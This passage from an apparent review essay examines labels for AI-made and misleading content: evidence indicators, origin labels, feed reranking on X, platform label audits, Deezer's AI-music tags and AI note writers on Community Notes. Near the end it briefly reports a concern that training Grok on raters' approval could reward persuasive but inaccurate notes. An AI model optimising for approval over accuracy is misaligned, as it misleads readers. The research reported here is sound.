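A descriptive label can give readers a reason to trust or doubt a text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an "evidence density" indicator, which shows how well outside sources support a text's claims, with a "Made with AI" label and with no label. The 81 participants read accurate summaries and fluent, made-up ones. Without a label, they rated the made-up summaries slightly higher than the accurate ones (6.28 against 5.78), a difference that could be due to chance. The "Made with AI" label acted as a blunt warning. With the indicator, they rated the accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than the made-up ones.

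The gain is very large, but the researchers set the indicator by hand, high for every accurate summary and empty for every made-up one. The experiment therefore measures how closely people follow a signal that is never wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether software can produce that signal.

Their program splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and gives each search result a weight:

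*w* = reputation of the site × (share of the claim's keywords that appear in the result)³.

Government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news organisations have a reputation of 1, Reddit and X have 0.1, and most others have 0.5. The score for the whole text is

*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh[(1/5) × the sum over claims of (the sum of *w* for that claim)^1.2],

where tanh keeps the result below 1. *P* measures inconsistency. The program has the language model answer the same question five times, and *P* is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

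Suppose a text makes three claims, the program finds two highly reputable pages for each, and the five answers agree. The score is 0.88 if all the keywords match and 0.11 if only half of them do.

On 200 answers from a small language model, 41 of them false according to a GPT-4o judge, the full score had an AUROC of 0.535, barely above chance. The evidence part alone had an AUROC of 0.47, and the inconsistency measure alone had one of 0.60. The formula may explain why the evidence part failed. It counts matching names, so a page that debunks a claim can raise the score as much as a page that confirms it. It also adds up the support without dividing by the number of claims, so a text with three well-supported claims and twenty invented ones can score as high as a text with only the three.

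Readers would therefore have followed the indicator closely and, with the current program, learned almost nothing from it. Better claim-checkers exist, but this study did not show their output to anyone.

### Crediting how somebody used AI

The November 2026 study *Unspectacular Feed* tested a more detailed origin label. Its system lets creators state which AI techniques they used and why, attach the source picture, and mark the AI-generated parts of an image. A detector checks for likely undeclared AI use. Viewers can open this record, see the creator's past disclosures, or blur the generated parts of pictures.

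Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, three with fully generated pictures, three with partly edited ones and three with originals. Fourteen of them found that the disclosed information helped them decide how much to trust an image. In 26 of 135 ratings, though, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust what the picture showed. On a five-point scale, average credibility was 1.53 for fully generated pictures, 2.33 for partly edited ones and 4.27 for originals. Giving generated or edited pictures less credibility is reasonable if a viewer wants evidence of what happened.

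The study also had 15 creators fill in disclosures. Nine labelled a fully generated picture of an airstrike as a simulated scene, but two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup". Nine attached a "source" picture to a radar image that came with no original. Eight said that detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. The paper also describes an experiment on news sites in which detailed disclosures made readers check sources more but lowered their trust and their subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail.

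No group in *Unspectacular Feed* saw a plain "AI-generated" label, and the pictures differed in subject as well as origin, so the study can't show whether crediting works better than the plain label.

### Reordering a feed without showing a label

A platform can also act on a machine's judgement of content without telling readers what that judgement is. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server. A language model there scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The system counted a post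 as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. The extension then showed participants the feed in a new order, with a delay of about three seconds when they first opened it.

The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats or Republicans who used X and saw at least some politics there. The study lasted ten days, and the extension didn't alter anyone's feed for the first three. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their usual order. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

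| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. In surveys placed in the feed, people with fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and less sad while scrolling, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers last measured warmth the day after the experiment ended. They found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

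The study is the best evidence here that machine judgements of content can change people's attitudes during ordinary use of a platform. Its model judged posts as a content labeller would, but the judgements affected only the order of the posts. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience. Reordering removes no posts and doesn't depend on readers noticing and understanding a label. But readers can't see the judgements, so they can't check or dispute them. If the model mistakes sharp but fair criticism for hostility, the critic loses readers without anyone knowing why.

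The experiment measured a feeling, so it doesn't show whether people would believe fewer false claims. It also had no group that saw the same posts in their usual order with a visible label such as "hostile to the other party". Such a group would have shown whether the benefit depended on seeing fewer hostile posts or could also come from a warning about them.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments tested each kind of label, including incorrect labels, on the same mix of true and false, human-made and AI-made posts.

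| Experiment | Items that carried labels or verdicts | Labels tested | Were some labels wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | AI pictures with false claims | Origin, content and both | No |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI pictures of events that never happened | Origin and content | No |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | All four combinations | Origin | Yes |
| He and colleagues | True and false headlines | Chatbot's verdict on the content | Yes |
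| Zhang and colleagues | True and made-up summaries | Origin and level of support | No |

The missing experiment would extend the design of Höltervennhoff and colleagues. For the flood, it would need four posts: a generated picture of a flood that never happened, an old photograph falsely captioned as showing that flood, a generated picture illustrating a real flood, and a genuine photograph of a real flood. Participants would see them with no label, an origin label, a content label or both labels. Each participant would see many posts on different subjects, so that the result did not depend on one town or picture.

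The organisers would also have to choose how often the labels are wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put wrong labels on a third of the posts, which is useful for seeing whether people notice, but origin labels and content labels fail at different rates and on different posts. A fair comparison would base each label's errors on tests of real detectors, watermarks and content labellers, and leave some posts unlabelled where those tools miss them. It would also include a content label that gives only a verdict and one that gives a fact with a source, because readers may be able to catch mistakes in the second.

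A wrong "false" label on a photograph of a real flood could mislead readers more directly than a wrong "AI-generated" label, which misleads them only if they infer that the flood is invented. The "false" label means that the flood is invented, and He and colleagues found that people believe such labels even when they are wrong.

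## Audits of what platforms label

On platforms, an origin label appears only if the uploader discloses using AI or the platform's software detects it, whereas in experiments researchers decide which posts carry a label. Outside researchers have begun to measure how often platforms apply these labels.

### How platforms decide

Besides marks, detectors and uploaders' own disclosures, a platform can draw on signals from its own AI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues compared four platforms' published rules on 8 August 2026:

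| Platform | What uploaders must label | Signals the platform says it uses | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio, but not images | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard marks | "AI info", sometimes only in the post description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that AI made or somebody significantly edited | TikTok's own AI effects, C2PA | "Contains AI-generated media" or "Creator labeled as AI-generated" |
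| X | Nothing | None named | "Made with AI" |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA, an internal system | "AI", sometimes only in the post description |

The same file can get a prominent label, a hidden one or none, depending on where someone posts it. One reason, according to Meta's help page, is that Meta shows "AI info" on the post if the marks in a file show that AI created it, but puts the notice in a menu if they show only that AI modified it. This spares photographers who retouch their pictures from a prominent label. But somebody who uses an AI editing tool to add floodwater to a real photograph of a high street may also get only the less visible notice.

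In May 2026, YouTube introduced its internal detection system and made its labels more prominent. On Shorts, its short vertical videos, the label is now an overlay on the video itself. Social Media Today reports that unrealistic or slightly altered videos still have the notice only in the expanded description. Creators can remove a label that the internal system added, but not one based on stronger evidence. This lets them correct false positives, but it also lets deceptive creators remove correct labels.

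In November 2026 X showed advertisers a test version of automatic labels that explain how somebody used AI in a post and why the system flagged it. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X hopes creators will dispute wrong flags, which would help train the system.

On 2 December Meta announced that it would reduce the reach of creators who do not disclose realistic AI content (Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*). The rule covers images as well as video and audio, and creators can appeal against wrong detections (Puri (2026), in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). The rule closes the gap for images in the table above. But Meta can only penalise creators whose AI use it detects, so someone who removes the marks from a file to deceive people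 may risk little by not disclosing that AI made it.

### How an outside audit works

Platforms publish few figures on their labels. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no filter for labelling in these four platforms' entries. Only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown for synthetic media, and 99.97% of those concern content the platform removed or demoted.

Auditors use two methods. They can collect posts as an ordinary user would find them, have people judge which ones AI made, and count how many of those carry a label. Or they can generate files with known AI tools, upload them and see which ones the platform labels.

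Rijsbosch and colleagues used both an upload test and a sample of real posts. In an upload test, the auditors know for certain which files are AI-made, because they made the files themselves. But those files usually still have the marks that identify them as AI-made, whereas people who want to deceive may remove the marks before posting. A sample of real posts includes their posts, but its results depend on what the annotators can recognise as AI-made.

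### What users find

At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from fresh accounts for 20 keywords. Fifteen covered subjects where fakes can harm the public, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They collected 150 posts per keyword on each platform. After they removed duplicates, posts from before late August 2023 and posts with several pictures, 10,722 remained. They had to scrape the posts because the platforms' official research interfaces leave out the AI labels.

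| Platform | Posts with an AI label, risk keywords | Posts with an AI label, AI keywords | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels that creators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown |

These shares don't measure how well each platform labels AI-made posts. Instagram may have more labels than X because it labels better, because it has more AI-made posts, or both.

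To find out how many AI-made posts went unlabelled, three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They marked a picture or video as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs. They then judged whether it was a deepfake under the European Commission's guidelines, imagining a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed. In doubtful cases they counted it as a deepfake.

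All three coded the first 50 posts, and pairs of them coded the rest. The pairs agreed on whether the content was generated or manipulated for 83% of posts and on whether it was a deepfake for 84%, with a kappa of 0.68 for both, which counts as substantial agreement. They agreed less on some of the separate tests for a deepfake, such as whether the content looked like a genuine recording (κ = 0.55). They settled every disagreement by discussion.

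They identified 177 generated or manipulated posts, 75 of them deepfakes. Searches for the risk keywords had found 43 of the deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) carried the platform's AI label. That count includes any labels that creators added themselves, so the platforms may have detected fewer than 14. With just 43 posts, the uncertainty from sampling runs from roughly 20% to 47%. Labels were much more common on the AI-made posts found with the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption also tick the disclosure box.

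The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few reached very large audiences. Two to four weeks after collection, four of the 75 had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. Some of the deepfakes showed invented war footage, and others appeared within longer video compilations, where a viewer might not expect them.

A label can also be part of the picture. Of the 141 posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or rendered in 3D, 31 contained a visible notice such as a watermark or the letters "AI". On 14 of these, the only notice was a small Gemini sign in a corner, which many viewers would not understand.

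On the German experiment's figures, labels start to lower total belief in fakes once platforms label somewhere between one in nine and one in six of them. The audit's labelling rate of one third is above that range, but it covers only fakes that the annotators recognised.

### Files of known origin

On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool made both, so they had 17 files. They uploaded each one to every platform that accepted it and checked for a label after 24 hours. Fifteen contained machine-readable marks, and the two from the company Luma had only a visible watermark.

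| Platform | Uploads with a label | Marked files that the platform missed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | Kling image and video |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | OpenAI image and video; Adobe, Kling and Runway images |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Everything from Meta, CapCut, Adobe, HappyHorse and Kling |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | Grok, Kling and OpenAI videos |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Leaving out Luma's unmarked files raises the rate only to 65% (34 of 52), so missing marks explain few of the failures. TikTok says it reads C2PA records, but it labelled neither of OpenAI's files, though both had valid records. X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and none from the other six tools, which suggests that it recognises particular companies' files and does not read every standard mark. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only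 in the post description.

YouTube labelled Luma's video and Instagram labelled Luma's image, although the auditors' tools had found no machine-readable mark in either. The platforms may have read the visible watermark or used a detector instead.

The researchers then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which marks remained. Most of the metadata was gone. The surviving marks were mainly the invisible watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as a C2PA record.

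Suppose a viewer downloads the generated flood picture from a platform that labelled it correctly, then posts it on another. If the picture came from a tool that adds only metadata, the second platform may have nothing to read, because the first platform removed the metadata. If it came from Gemini, the watermark is probably still there, but it helps only if the second platform checks for it.

The test was small, with at most two files per tool, one plain prompt and one account that uploaded everything in a short time. A single software update could change a platform's score considerably.

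### What has improved since 2025

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, ran its first upload test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

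Indicator's second test, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test. Whether a file got a label also depended on the device used to upload it.

Incompatible marks caused some of the misses. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta marks its images with a plain metadata field that IPTC defines, and the other platforms evidently did not read it reliably, or did not read it at all.

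Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. Part of that rise is probably real, but the two audits used different samples. Indicator tested many files from each of three companies' tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues tested one or two from each of ten. Such results can be unstable. For example, YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September, though that video came through a tool for developers, which may have made a difference.

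AI Forensics found AI material in about a quarter of Instagram and TikTok search results in June 2025. About half of the AI content on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram had a label, usually added by the creator, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). A second AI Forensics study, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, followed 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. It found that 55% of that content had no label and that TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%.

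By August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, so the platform had added most of them. This is the clearest improvement across the audits, because it is large and appears even though the studies sampled different accounts. The overall labelling rates are harder to compare. AI Forensics counted hashtags as labels, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues did not, and only their audit concentrated on deepfakes. A 2025 master's thesis found platform labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags, compared with 33% of the AI-keyword posts in the 2026 audit. This does not necessarily mean that YouTube became worse at labelling, because a search for "ai" also returns real footage of people talking about AI, which needs no label.

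### What the auditors cannot see

Annotators miss convincing fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues marked 14 posts as unclear, and five posts that they had judged either unclear or free of signs of AI generation carried a platform's AI label. The platforms had either detected marks invisible to people or labelled genuine footage by mistake, and the audit does not show which.

The missed fakes could raise or lower the 33% rate. If those five posts were deepfakes from the risk keywords, and the only ones the annotators missed, the rate would be 40% (19 of 48). If the annotators had also missed 20 unlabelled deepfakes, it would be 28% (19 of 68). The second case becomes more likely as video generators improve, since a skilled deceiver removes both the visible flaws and the marks.

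Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues also uploaded only AI-made files, so their tests measure how often platforms fail to label AI content but not how often they wrongly label human-made posts. A better test would add original photographs, photographs retouched with ordinary software, and photographs with a small AI edit. Auditors could then check whether Meta still wrongly labels real pictures, as it did in 2024, and whether its new penalty for non-disclosure falls on people who have nothing to disclose.

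None of these audits measures how the labels affect viewers or whether the posts make false claims. The coders asked whether a picture would falsely appear authentic or truthful, and a realistic illustration of a real flood could meet that test. Even if platforms labelled all AI-generated content, most misleading posts would have no AI label. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. It describes the posts with AI content as largely unlabelled.

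If labels reached a third of TikTok's AI-made falsehoods, about 8% of all misleading posts there would carry one. With perfect detection, the share would be 24% on TikTok and under 3% on Instagram. The 8% is only a rough estimate because these samples differed from the audit's, but better detection of AI could reach only a small part of the problem.

### Labelling AI-made music

For music, origin matters more than truth, because a song seldom makes a claim that anyone wants checked. The Paris streaming service Deezer has tagged albums with AI-generated tracks since June 2025. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives Deezer's figures for October 2026:

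- Nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive each day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days.
- Deezer detected over 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026.
- They account for only 1–3% of plays.
- In 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent.

The fraud works because services pay musicians according to their share of plays. Suppose a service divides €1 million among 100 million plays, or one cent per play. AI tracks get 2% of plays, or 2 million, and bots account for 85% of those. Without any checks, the fraudsters would collect €17,000 that would otherwise go to other musicians. They could do the same with music made without AI, but AI makes it easy to spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single one stands out.

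Deezer leaves plays out of royalty payments when it detects manipulation of any kind, whether a person or AI made the track. The AI tag instead takes a track out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, which limits how many real listeners it reaches. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI music and says that any decision to stop needs careful thought. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that the company announced in July that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months.

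Deezer also has an easier task than Instagram. It receives the audio files directly, and it can train its detector on output from the few generators that most uploaders use, such as Suno and Udio. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI music. That figure doesn't count human-made tracks wrongly flagged as AI. If 90,000 AI tracks and 80,000 human-made tracks arrive in a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-made ones, about 99% of its flags are right, but 800 human-made tracks a day lose their place in recommendations. Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate, and an outside test would be stronger evidence.

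In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the pollster Ipsos, 80% agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer contrasts the 74% of streaming users who thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music with the 57% of its new subscribers who already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large collection is enough to count. But the 57% comes from the libraries of over 53,000 people who joined in October, so it doesn't depend on whether listeners can recognise AI-generated music by ear.

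Deezer plans to let users exclude fully AI-generated tracks from their searches by the end of 2026. The option serves a preference, so it works regardless of the excluded songs' quality. Labelling AI-assisted music will be harder, since 45% of the people surveyed accept that a favourite artist may use AI to produce, mix or master a track, and Deezer would have to decide how much of that help requires a label.

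## Machine-written notes on X

Community Notes on X is the largest public record of machines describing content on a live platform. X publishes every note, the pseudonymous ratings it received, and the code that decides which notes appear under posts. Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts, called AI note writers, draft notes alongside volunteers. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street, covers the first seven months, when people and AI note writers wrote a total of 423,915 notes.

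### From a request to a draft

Any user can press "Request a Community Note" on a post, and X also treats replies such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that people doubt it. X sorts these posts into four feeds by the strength of these signals, and AI note writers pick posts from the feeds. In June 2026 the smallest feed had about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

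Developers outside X can run a note writer, but X first checks its 50 latest drafts. Nearly all the links must work, nearly all the notes must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must predict that raters would find enough of them helpful. After that, the number of notes the writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes.

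An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human volunteers don't have to meet this standard. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, so their average hit rate, the difference between the two, is about 1.4%.

The most active AI writer is X's own, the Community Writer. It works in four steps:

1. A model predicts whether a post is likely to end up with a shown note, and drops most posts from the larger feeds.
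2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence. Each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably find unhelpful. If a draft claims that a picture is out of context, one of these models compares screenshots of the post and the cited page. For the old flood photograph, the cited page would have to contain the same photograph.
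4. Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks unlikely to succeed.

Few posts get through all four steps. The program drafted notes on 76,787 of the 682,889 posts in the largest feed over 28 days in June 2026. It submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

The rating form labels AI-written notes in purple text, so raters see an origin label on a note that is itself a content label. Any distrust they have of AI is already reflected in the scores these notes receive.

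### The rule for showing a note

Contributors rate a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out how X combines the ratings. Every hour, a program looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings under this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

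The program estimates people's viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without being given them. In practice, these estimates line up closely with left and right in politics. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some smaller conditions.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1, and each rater's generosity plus the overall average is 0.2. All 80 people on one side find the first note helpful, but only 2 of the 20 on the other side do. The formula fits if the note has a helpfulness of 0.35 and a viewpoint of 0.45, since 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 on one side and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the other. X does not show this note, although 82% of raters found it helpful. X does show the second note, which 70% of each side find helpful, giving it a helpfulness of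 0.50 and a viewpoint of 0.

The program also penalises notes with few ratings. It pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, much as if the note had nine extra ratings of no value. If *r* is the average support that remains after allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, and *k* is the number of ratings, the final score is

*r* × *k* / (*k* + 9).

To reach 0.40, a note needs an *r* of 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.42 with 200. This penalty on notes with few ratings stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and met every other main condition. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But 69% of the older notes got no further ratings from established contributors after the third day.

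### People and a program on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched for evidence, and a second decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The program skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with the 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

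The raw figures favoured the human notes, but the comparison was uneven. The program could write only after enough users had flagged a post, and two thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the scoring rule rewards notes with more ratings. The gap nearly disappears when the comparison covers only notes with at least 30 ratings, or only notes that appeared within an hour of a rival on the same post:

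| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| X showed the note | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Raters judged it not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| X showed it, among notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| X showed it, among notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Li and Bakker's main correction uses individual ratings instead of the outcome for each note. Their statistical model accounts for each rater's viewpoint and generosity and for differences between notes. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, more steeply on the right. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters' ratings of an AI note were "helpful", compared with 68% for a human note. Among right-leaning raters, the figures were 73% and 67%.

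For the other correction, the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's scoring program on those alone. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. Of the AI notes, 2.4% would have qualified for display, compared with 1.9% of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The program's notes were about as good as the human ones, and raters rejected far fewer of them. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. If each post counts equally, AI notes had the higher helpfulness score in 46% of comparisons. The program also kept to subjects where it could find evidence, whereas people write about any subject that bothers them.

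The program's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes. Raters who were less than fully satisfied cited "not needed" in 37% of their ratings of AI notes and 26% of their ratings of human ones. The program often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them.

### All notes over seven months

Purnell's figures look far better for AI notes. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes, and X showed 18.0% of those, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict of helpful or unhelpful, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. X showed one AI note for every 304 ratings of AI notes, and one human note for every 908 ratings of human notes.

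Most of that gap probably comes from which posts each group writes about. On the posts that Li and Bakker's program chose, X showed 18.0% of the human notes too, twice the rate for human notes in general. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. About 18% of human notes argue that the post is not misleading, an option that AI writers don't have. X's quota also limits weak AI writers, so they contribute few notes to the average.

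*Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes*, by Gong and Wu (2026), finds AI notes less helpful than those of expert contributors. This is compatible with Purnell's result because Purnell's human average includes thousands of people who write rarely and badly. Li and Bakker's program had a higher success rate than 85% of human writers, but the other 15% did at least as well as the program.

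X's newest note-writing program may have overtaken the top human writers by one measure. Miller and colleagues report that 29% of the ratings given to its notes in June went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the top human writers, who make up 3.5% of active writers. But the program raises its figure by deleting weak notes before they receive many ratings, and its designers made the comparison.

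### Notes that people and Grok revise together

In February 2026 X added a third kind of note, the "collaborative note", which Grok drafts when an experienced contributor flags a post. Contributors rate the note and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 note versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts, along with their 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

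Two fifths of the suggestions challenged a claim, and another fifth were about whether the post needed a note. About 5% objected to AI taking part. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of sources (38%) and edits to the wording (31%), and rarely acted on value judgements (1%). The final version of a note usually scored higher than the first, and notes with more revisions gained more. Some of that gain may be luck, because X is most likely to replace poorly rated versions, and a note whose first score was low by chance would tend to score higher next time anyway.

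Still, X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. Every version counts as a separate note, so the share of posts on which X showed a collaborative note was higher, but it was at most about 3%. The main obstacle was a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had 5, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones, and only 41% of the people who had rated a first version came back to rate the second. However, 77% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note.

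### How late notes arrive and what they do

Posts spread more slowly once a note appears on them. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds of authors deleting them by 103%. Both studies examined notes from before AI writers became common. X's public data don't include how often people share a post, so Purnell could not test whether AI notes have the same effect.

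Notes prevent fewer reposts when they appear late. Laprevotte cites research finding that X shows only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halts 46% of later reposts and only 20% are still to come, it prevents about 9% of the total, compared with 23% if it had appeared halfway through. This may be why, as Laprevotte reports, the gradual introduction of Community Notes produced only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

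Times vary widely around the 26-hour average. Purnell found that half the AI notes with a verdict got it within 6.0 hours of being written, and half the human ones within 6.3, but a tenth of each took nearly two days. Writing notes faster can therefore save only part of the time. On posts where X's program and another writer both proposed notes, the program was first 60% of the time. Its notes make up 52% of shown notes and get 55% of the views, or about 13% more views per note than other notes. This may be because they arrive earlier or because the program tends to pick popular posts.

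Laprevotte proposes changing the rule for showing notes instead. X would show a note if its ratings were stronger, on each of eight measures, than those of several notes that X had shown before. A note with few but good ratings could then qualify without waiting. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, the rule showed 35,945 that X had not. In X's public rating data, a sampled group of raters had found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had shown. But for notes that both rules chose, the new rule showed them a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

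In July 2026, X was also working on alerts for users who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later got a note, according to *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026). The alerts could inform the people responsible for most of the engagement, but they could not undo the reposts.

### Helpful is not the same as true

Supporters of content labels can point out that users ask for these notes, that people from opposing political camps approve them, and that readers trust them more than bare misinformation warnings because notes explain what is wrong. But a note rated "helpful" may still be false. None of the studies of AI notes on X checked the accuracy of a sample of the notes shown to users. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues that checked a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. People wrote those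 notes, though, and vaccines are covered by authoritative sources that a new rumour would lack.

Li and Bakker's data offer indirect evidence. The news sites that AI notes cited had slightly better ratings for factual reporting than those that human notes cited (3.5 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5). But a note can misstate what a good source says, and the rating service covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human ones.

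One of the two Grok models in X's own program had extra training on past notes and their ratings, so that it would write notes people find helpful. Li and colleagues had warned in 2025 that such training could reward notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Nobody has published a test of whether this has happened.

Accurate notes often go unshown, too. Purnell found notes rated "not helpful" that were factually right but irrelevant, such as one that correctly identified the origin of a cartoon character in an obvious joke. If a correct note pleases one political side and offends the other, X never shows it. This is a serious gap for posts on war or politics, though X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

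A note can mislead people even if X never publishes it. In 2025, an AI draft misdated a protest video. Raters never approved the draft, but contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of it spread. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the screenshots. The post has since disappeared from X.

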